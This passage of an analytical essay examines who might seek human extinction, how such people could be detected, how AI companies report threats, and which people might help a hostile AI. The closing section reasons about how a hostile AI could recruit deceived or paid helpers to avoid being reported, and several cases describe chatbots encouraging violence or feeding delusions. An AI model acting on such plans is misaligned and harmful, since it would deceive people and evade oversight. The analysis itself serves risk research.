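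Insider access could make up for most of the other weaknesses, because an employer supplies the training, money and equipment. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think existing controls probably make it very unlikely that a single insider could launch a nuclear weapon, though some countries may have weaker checks than the United States.

Successionists have better access to advanced AI than any of the four types in the table because some of them build it. Most, however, would accept extinction rather than seek it. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that insiders would become a significant threat if one radicalised computer scientist with access to a large data centre could build a superintelligence. Such a person would need no followers and little money of their own.

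## Could omnicidal people be detected in time?

A radicalised computer scientist with access to a data centre would be hard to spot, because such access is normal for the job. Other kinds of agents usually reveal more. Groups recruit, preach and buy things, lone attackers often tell someone their plans, and idealists publish their ideas. But many harmless people do the same things, which makes the dangerous ones hard to identify.

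Even a conspicuous group can hide its plans, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years. But a group's secrecy depends on every member's silence, and two of RISE's recruits broke theirs.

Environmental extremists and people who want to end suffering or life are often open about their beliefs, as James Lee was, because they want to persuade others. But publishing a belief is very weak evidence of violent intent. Philosophers have debated the benevolent world-exploder since 1958, and there is no record of any of them hurting anyone because of it.

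Insiders with legitimate access may reveal the least, since they need no recruits and make no unusual purchases. Evidence on mass shooters seems to suggest otherwise. Police and Security News' *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) reports that most American mass shooters were insiders at the place they attacked, such as employees or students, and that most revealed their plans. But these shooters were often angry with colleagues or classmates, and they needed only a gun. Someone planning to misuse a laboratory has a stronger reason to keep quiet, because they could lose their access after one alarming remark.

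### How often do lone attackers tell someone?

Researchers call it "leakage" when someone reveals an intention to do harm before an attack. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, looked for it in American shootings between 1966 and 2019 that killed at least four people. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, covered 1999 to 2024. RUSI (2016), a British defence institute, and an FBI study summarised in WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) provide figures for terrorists who act alone. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, also cite a 2014 study by Paul Gill and colleagues.

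| Source | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, in WaterISAC | 52 lone terrorist attacks in the US | Someone knew of the research, planning or preparation | 25% |
| RUSI | Lone-actor terrorists | Attacker revealed extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters | Attacker revealed an intention to do harm | 46.5% |
| Gill and colleagues, in Rose and Morrison | 119 lone-actor terrorists and plotters | Family or friends knew of the intention | 64% |
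| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 US mass shooters | Attacker revealed violent thoughts or intentions | 85.7% |

The highest figure is misleading, because Schildkraut and colleagues identified 370 shootings but studied only the 171 with known warning signs. If none of the other shooters leaked their intentions, the rate for all the shootings would be about 40%. Gill's figure may also be too high, since his sample includes people who only planned an attack, some of whom the police may have caught because they talked. Probably about half of lone attackers tell someone something beforehand.

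What they reveal is often vague. Only 35 of the 170 shooters in Peterson's study (21%) specifically threatened a shooting. Rose and Morrison studied 31 Americans inspired by the Islamic State and found that they tended to declare their support online and in writing, but were more likely to discuss their intentions and plans aloud with people they believed were sympathisers. Monitoring the internet will therefore reveal opinions more easily than plans.

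People who hear a warning often don't report it. In Schildkraut's sample, somebody reported the leakage in 37.7% of cases, and the police heard about it in 25.7%. These figures understate how useful reporting is, because the study includes only attacks that took place. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) describes, for example, a Maryland teenager who wrote a plan for two school shootings and told a fellow hospital patient about the document. The patient reported him, and police arrested him in 2024.

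It is unclear whether omnicidal people would leak as often. Hagy analysed 319 American domestic terrorists and found that those who wanted fame were about three times as likely as the others to announce or threaten their attacks. People who want no survivors have less reason to seek fame. Peterson and colleagues found no link with fame, although only 12 of their shooters sought it. They concluded that leakage is more often a cry for help from suicidal people, which would make detection more hopeful, because an omnicidal person may well be suicidal. But only 17 of the 51 shooters whose crimes involved psychosis leaked, so someone who believes a voice has ordered them to end the world may be harder to detect.

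### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent test would be nearly useless for finding omnicidal people in the general population, because there are so few of them. Suppose that 800 of the world's eight billion people are omnicidal, and that a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 792 people and wrongly flag about eight million, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

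A government that locked up everyone the test flagged would imprison about 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, and would still miss eight omnicidal people. For half of the people flagged to be omnicidal, the test could wrongly flag only about one person in ten million.

A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 784 true cases and 8,000 false ones, so about one in 11 of the people still flagged would be a true case. But two tests of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a novelist who writes about the end of the world.

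Research on warning signs does not solve the problem. The shooters in Schildkraut's study showed an average of 6.6 worrying behaviours each, most commonly anger, a desire to kill, suicidal thoughts, isolation and depression. The study did not include people who behaved in these ways but never attacked anyone, so it cannot show how often such signs are false alarms. John Wyman, who ran the FBI unit behind the study of lone terrorists, told UPI (2019) that there is "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat.

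### Screening people with access

Screening works better when it is limited to people with access to dangerous tools. The table shows how the same hypothetical test performs on everyone and on two groups of 10,000 people with such access.

| Who takes the test | Omnicidal people expected | Wrongly flagged | Flags for each true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | About 8 million | About 10,000 |
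| 10,000 people who have access by chance | 0.001 | 10 | About 10,000 |
| 10,000 people, if the omnicidal are 1,000 times as likely to gain access | About 1 | 10 | About 11 |

If chance alone decides who has access, the test is no more accurate than before, and all ten people it flags are almost certainly harmless. But an employer can interview ten people, check their references and talk to their colleagues, which no government could do for eight million. Someone wrongly flagged would also lose a job rather than their freedom. The test becomes much more accurate only if omnicidal people deliberately seek access, which is also when screening matters most.

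Employers can also protect dangerous tools without identifying who might misuse them. If a laboratory never lets anyone work alone with its most dangerous material, an omnicidal employee would need an accomplice or a lapse in enforcement.

Screening at hiring will miss anyone who changes later. Strict rules can make people harder to help, because a pilot or scientist who expects to lose a career over depression has a reason to hide it, as Lubitz did. An employer that offered treatment and a way back to work would probably learn of more cases.

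### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Screening would stop working if nearly everyone had access to a dangerous technology. In the vulnerable world that Bostrom describes, punishment would not deter everyone, so the authorities would have to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded, which no state can do today.

To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and flags anything suspicious to a human officer, who reviews it and decides whether to intervene. Bostrom presents the danger as one reason to build such a system, but says other reasons could outweigh it, and he does not recommend building one now. He also worries that there might be no time to build one after the dangerous technology appeared.

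The proposal partly avoids the base-rate problem because it targets actions, such as assembling a weapon, rather than beliefs or personality. Far fewer innocent people assemble anything resembling a weapon than have angry thoughts. But the system would have to assess everyone continuously. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would face 8,000 daily false alarms, and some of those alarms would send armed police to innocent people's homes.

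Abuse is a more serious objection than error. The recordings would also reveal every journalist's sources and every opposition meeting. A government that had them might never lose power, and Bostrom himself counts permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. The most dangerous insiders might be the system's own operators. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism makes people despise humanity, the system could also make some people omnicidal.

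Bostrom's argument holds for the world he describes, where civilisation would almost certainly be ruined without such surveillance, but it does not justify that surveillance today. As long as few people can use the most dangerous tools, governments can get much of the same protection by controlling access to them, with far less risk of tyranny.

### What AI companies watch for

AI companies already monitor far more people than any laboratory could screen. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags worrying conversations with ChatGPT and trained staff then read them in context. This human review is meant to remove most of the false alarms. The company tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

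The approach failed in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's account, and the company banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police released the killer's name. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of the company, reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and that some had wanted to contact the police.

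OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company contacts the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the same account. The company made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one report per million. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also has not revealed how many of the reports concerned someone dangerous. The Community Safety Report it plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026) would be much more useful if it included that number.

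Two cases show how hard it is to judge whether a threat is serious. In August 2026 a user told Anthropic's model Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police four days later, and the man said he had been joking. In October, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, does not object to either report but complains that Anthropic has not published its threshold for reporting users.

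Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, describes a clearer case, in which a former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, detectives compared the conversations with messages he had sent her, and he pleaded guilty. The article also raises the concern that people who fear being reported will stop confiding in chatbots, which may make those who most need help harder to find.

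None of these people is known to have wanted humanity dead. A rule about imminent harm works for someone who is about to shoot a particular victim, but it could easily miss someone whose plan will take years. Monitoring for dangerous biological work, which Anthropic also does, is more relevant to extinction because it focuses on what someone is trying to make. Neither kind of monitoring covers a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

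### Can a typology do harm?

Lists of dangerous types can make harmless people look suspicious. Hundreds of millions of people expect the end of the world, but almost none of them want to cause it. The same is true of environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off with fewer people and of philosophers who write about whether extinction would be bad.

People with mental illnesses face a particular risk, because research links mental illness to acting alone. Rose and Morrison cite a study in which lone terrorists were 13.49 times as likely as those in groups to have a mental illness. But a diagnosis is almost no help in finding attackers. CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026) concludes that suicidal feelings and acute crises are more relevant to prevention than a diagnosis alone.

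Stigma can also make attacks harder to prevent. Friends, relatives and fellow believers are the people most likely to hear a warning, and they have a reason to keep quiet if they expect the police to treat their whole congregation or online forum as suspects. Peterson and colleagues likewise warn that punishing people for leaking will discourage others from doing so.

Publicity is a separate problem. A quarter of the shooters Schildkraut examined had studied earlier mass shooters, and a list of history's most extreme killers could appeal to someone who wants to be on it. OpenAI now limits what ChatGPT will reveal about past attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This may keep material from some imitators, but it also hinders historians and people trying to prevent violence. Researchers can reduce the risk by leaving out methods and not making killers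 seem impressive.

Sorting people by what they want and do, rather than by what they believe, would reduce the stigma. Someone who stores food for the end of the world and someone who tries to bring it about may hold the same beliefs, but only the second person's aim should concern the police. Many police forces and schools already take this approach when they use threat assessment to judge whether someone may become violent. Assessors look at whether the person has moved from a grievance to thinking about violence, and then to planning and preparing it.

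An attacker's professed beliefs can also be a poor guide to why they kill. Langman cites research suggesting that many attackers first want to commit violence and later find a justification for it. For example, Omar Mateen, who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, claimed allegiance to several terrorist organisations, including some that were enemies of one another.

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that studying motives helps police and intelligence agencies decide whom to assess first. Agencies can do this without singling out whole communities if they consider motive only after someone's behaviour has raised concern. But aims are harder to observe than creeds, and investigators usually have to infer them from what a person says. They could mistake an argument that human extinction would be good for a plan to cause it, so they also need evidence that the person has begun to act.

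## Which types could side with an AI hostile to humanity?

An omnicidal person who began to act might use an AI or be used by one. A hostile AI, meaning one whose goals would lead it to kill or permanently disempower humanity, might need people for physical work, legal authority or access to a building. There appears to be no documented case of anyone knowingly helping such an AI. The types of people most willing to help would not always be those who want humanity dead.

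### Tool, creation or ally

A person can use an AI as a tool for their own aims, or build or release a hostile AI by giving it harmful goals or removing its safeguards. Knowingly helping an AI that already has its own aims is different, because the person must accept a plan they did not choose and the risk that the AI may abandon them.

ChaosGPT, an early and much-publicised experiment, was not an ally in this sense. In April 2023 someone took Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it searched the web for destructive weapons, tweeted about a Soviet nuclear bomb to attract followers, and tried to enlist another AI agent, which replied that it worked only for peace. Its only effect on the world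 was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT's user chose its goals, so it had no independent aims for anyone to support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. AI agents are far more capable now, so its failure doesn't show what a similar program could do today.

In 2023 Gary Ackerman told Stone that terrorists would find it extremely difficult to create a malevolent AI, and called the idea highly speculative. He thought it more plausible that they would remove the safeguards from an AI someone else had built. That would require a dangerous AI to exist already, and Ackerman did not know whether one would exist in five years, in fifty, or ever.

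Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, which sorts omnicides by who intended them, has no category for an alliance between people and an AI. An event that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first on their list, and individuals come before AI systems. If someone knowingly helped an AI kill everyone, the event would count as omnicide by individuals, even if the AI had come up with the plan and done nearly all the work.

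Each category comes with an invented story. In the story about individuals, people commit atrocities in simulated worlds until talk of wiping out humanity becomes normal, and small groups then use AI to carry it out. Some want revenge for genocide or environmental damage. Others want to give AI a "fresh start", end suffering, or experience the ultimate feeling of power.

The story about AI systems includes human helpers, but none of them wants human extinction. An employee of an AI company hands over a copy of the company's system because he was bribed and is afraid to refuse. Later, a minority of humanity accepts two AI systems as its new government because it prefers to join a rising power. The AIs win a war with these people's help, keep the survivors entertained for a while, and then use them as building material and fuel.

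The stories are answers to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, not evidence that it will. But a hostile AI's helpers would plausibly be mostly greedy, frightened or opportunistic, since such people are far more common than omnicidal ones.

### Believers and environmentalists

An apocalyptic sect could fairly easily fit an AI into its prophecies. Torres imagined a sect that took an AI for God's instrument, and some people have already understood chatbots in religious terms. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports a lawsuit by a California man who says the chatbot reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode, before he attempted suicide. A sect whose leader had similar experiences might obey an AI without questioning its goals.

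But the known sects mostly expected their own members to be saved, and an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Aum Shinrikyo's members, for example, expected to survive in shelters, so they would have had no use for an AI that killed them there. The AI could rely on such a sect only as long as the sect believed it would be spared, so the sect would be deceived rather than a knowing ally. Members who expected to leave their bodies behind, as those of Heaven's Gate did, might keep helping after they learned that the AI would kill them, but Heaven's Gate itself did not want to cause the catastrophe it expected.

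Radical environmentalists are probably the least likely allies. Ted Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society, and AI depends on data centres, power stations and chip factories. An AI that removed people but kept the industry might also be worse for other species than people are. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, AI systems consume the rest of the living world as well as humanity.

Someone who cared only about getting rid of humans, as whoever wrote the Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto may have, could still accept an AI's help in the hope that the machines would break down once nobody was left to maintain them. This would work only if the AI could kill everyone but couldn't maintain itself, and if it could do both, nobody would be left to stop it.

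### Lone individuals and the Chail case

Lone individuals may be the most willing to partner with an AI, since they have no movement to consult and often nobody else to confide in, but they are also the least dependable.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes Chail's belief that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death.

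Sarai's replies both encouraged and discouraged Chail. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot said it did not think so, and it reassured him about acting earlier than planned. But on 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and gave himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he had abandoned the plan, and sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital.

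The plan was Chail's own, although the case is sometimes described as one in which a chatbot created an assassin. Early in 2021 he had thought of killing the Queen, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and the judge found that he was not psychotic at the time. He bought the crossbow in November and joined Replika in December. One psychiatrist thought that loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement, so the chatbot may well have strengthened his resolve. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had an aim of its own that the Queen's death would have served.

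Chail would have been a poor accomplice for a hostile AI. He was devoted to the chatbot Sarai and prepared to die, yet he gave up at the last moment because of something it had said two weeks earlier. He also wanted to kill only one person. A lone individual who hated the whole species might like an AI's plan better, but Eric Harris, who came closest to this type, kept thinking of people he would spare.

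### Would an AI reduce suffering?

People who want to end suffering have reason to distrust a hostile AI because it might create vast numbers of new sentient beings. Knutsson thinks this could happen if the AI expanded beyond Earth to gather resources for its goals. Humanity's death would then be followed by much more suffering.

Even a small chance that the AI would spread suffering through space could outweigh the benefit of preventing humanity's future suffering. Suppose that humanity's future would contain one unit of suffering, and that an AI that killed everyone would have a 1% chance of spreading through space and creating 1,000 units. Helping the AI would prevent one unit but add ten on average (0.01 × 1,000). These numbers are invented, but space is so large that the real ratio could be far larger.

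If humans would also spread through space, both futures might contain enormous suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to judge whether people or the AI would cause more of it. Knutsson also allows that someone might one day be confident enough in an AI's values that using it to kill everyone would be the best choice under either negative or traditional utilitarianism. That confidence would be hard to justify if the AI had acquired its aims independently and needed the person's help.

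These arguments would deter only someone who thought the matter through. A person driven mainly by despair, as Guy Bartkus may have been, might not ask what the AI would do after everyone was dead.

### Successionists and the worthy successor

Successionists' aims are the closest match to a hostile AI's, since they already accept that AI may replace humanity. A 2023 UK Government discussion paper mentions them alongside terrorists in discussing why people might give an AI harmful goals. But most successionists want a worthy successor, with experiences and values at least as good as ours. They too would consider it a disaster if an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with unfeeling machinery.

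Knutsson makes a similar argument about traditional utilitarians. If they released an AI to create a happier population and something went wrong, they could lose vast amounts of well-being or cause vast suffering. He concludes that a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly best for them.

This restraint depends on successionists recognising an unworthy successor. An AI that needed their help would have a strong incentive to seem conscious, kind and wise, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. A successionist could therefore know that an AI meant to replace humanity but misjudge whether it was a worthy successor.

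Convinced successionists would probably be the most reliable allies of any type, because their belief does not depend on a passing mood. Some of them also work at AI companies. Those who hope to merge with AI would presumably withdraw their support if they learned that it did not plan to include them.

The table summarises these judgements, which are inferences from what each type is known to want.

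| Type | Would they accept an AI as an ally? | Would the likely outcome suit them? | Could the AI rely on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic groups | Possibly, as a divine instrument | No, they expect to be saved | While they expect to be spared |
| Radical environmentalists | Rarely | Doubtful, if industry continued | No |
| Lone individuals | Often | Only if they want everyone dead | No |
| Those who want to end suffering or life | Possibly | Not if the AI created more sentient beings | Only if they trusted its values |
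| Successionists | Yes, if it seemed worthy | Only if it was worthy | Fairly well, until they had doubts |

### Does attachment matter more than wanting extinction?

All five types would help an AI because of what it might achieve. A forum essay, which its author calls half an April Fools' joke, argues that people might also help an AI because they love it. In its scenario, an AI seizes control of nuclear weapons to force humanity to make paper clips. "Rationalists" support the AI because they share its goal. "Believers" don't share that goal, and may even prefer a different one, but are so attached to the AI that they support it regardless.

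The author thinks believers would be more common and more dangerous. They might be willing to die for the AI, and they would be hard to detect because they don't have to hold any unusual opinion about humanity. The author doesn't estimate how many there would be, and the evidence in the essay is mostly the popularity of AI companions and performers.

Better evidence exists that people become attached to chatbots and that chatbots can influence them. The UK Government paper describes a companion app that quickly gained its users' trust, using a model that is now very old. One user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". The paper also cites an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an AI that favoured one side, and afterwards agreed with that side considerably more often. But changing someone's answer in a survey is much easier than persuading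 them to commit a crime.

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, found people who promoted what they took to be an AI's interests. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts and noticed a pattern that became common in April 2025. Users came to believe that a chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona, and they posted manifestos it had written. Some shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, while others campaigned for AI rights. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas began to direct such a project in about 30% of cases.

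These users resemble the essay's believers, but most of what they promoted was harmless. Some of the personas produced plans to replace the present civilisation, but Lopez calls these plans "very silly". The personas also may not have had any aims, because a text that encourages people to copy it can spread even if nothing intends it to. Lopez compares them to biological parasites, which need not intend any harm. *Persona Parasitology*, a later response, notes that this comparison has mostly been descriptive so far and asks what it would predict.

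The closest known case to a knowing alliance is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who killed himself in October 2025. *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) describes his father's lawsuit against Google, which alleges that Gavalas fell in love with the company's chatbot, Gemini, and came to believe it was a sentient superintelligence he had to free from captivity. The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini urged him to stage a "mass casualty event" near Miami's airport. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the lawsuit, he went there armed with knives to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never appeared.

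Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The lawsuit alleges that no safeguards were activated. Even if all its allegations are true, Gavalas was trying to rescue someone he loved, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he wanted humanity to end. There is also no evidence that Gemini was really pursuing a plan to escape, so he may have believed in an alliance that did not exist.

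Other people have developed delusions while using chatbots but have not become violent. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. After eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians and then entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

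Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. One case cannot rule out that the mania would have started anyway, or that the mania caused some of the heavy chatbot use. But the suggested mechanism is plausible. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains that chatbots can feed delusions by affirming grandiose or paranoid ideas. Chatbots that do this could make someone more willing to act, even if they don't give that person a new aim. The man in Østergaard's report wanted to save Europe, and Gavalas wanted to save Gemini.

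Attachment to an AI may well produce more potential helpers than omnicidal wishes do. Suppose 50 million people are strongly attached to an AI and one in 10,000 of them would knowingly help it do serious harm. That would be 5,000 people, near the top of the plausible range for omnicidal people worldwide. If the share were one in a million, there would be only 50. Nobody has measured how many people are this attached or what share of them would help, and a person who would break the law for an AI might still refuse to help it kill their family.

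An omnicidal person is dangerous with any sufficiently powerful weapon, whereas loving an AI makes someone dangerous only if the AI is hostile or appears to ask for something terrible. Attachment can also prevent violence, as it did when Chail remembered what Sarai had told him. So although attachment is a more important source of recruits for a hostile AI than omnicidal wishes are, it is not necessarily the greater danger overall.

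### Why a hostile AI might not want knowing allies

A capable AI might avoid recruiting people who wanted humanity dead, even if it could find them. They are rare, often unstable, and may already be known to the police. To look for them, the AI would also have to reveal its intentions to many people who would be horrified.

Deceived helpers would be much easier to find, because they could be employees who thought they were doing ordinary work. They also could not betray the plan unless they discovered it. Suppose an AI needed ten helpers who knew the plan, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the helpers were deceived and each had a 0.5% chance of discovering the plan and reporting it, that chance would fall to about 5%. The real chances are unknown, but RISE's recruits were less loyal than the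 knowing helpers in this example.

Paid helpers would be a compromise, since they would know they were doing something wrong but not necessarily what it was for. The bribed employee in Critch and Tsimerman's story is one example. But payments leave traces, and someone who helps for money may talk for more money or to avoid prison.

A person deceived into helping an AI may stop when a request becomes too strange, and will not take risks for a cause they know nothing about. An AI that needed someone to take such risks might therefore prefer a believer or a successionist. It could promise them a place in the world that followed, but they would have no way to enforce the promise once it no longer needed them. Only someone who wanted everyone dead, themselves included, would have nothing to lose if the AI turned on them, and the AI could still defeat that person's aim by creating new life.

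For a company guarding a powerful AI, why someone would help the AI may matter less than whether they have the opportunity. As in a laboratory, a rule against working alone would obstruct anyone who knowingly helped. It would protect less against deception by the AI, because an employee who thought a request was legitimate could ask a colleague to approve it.
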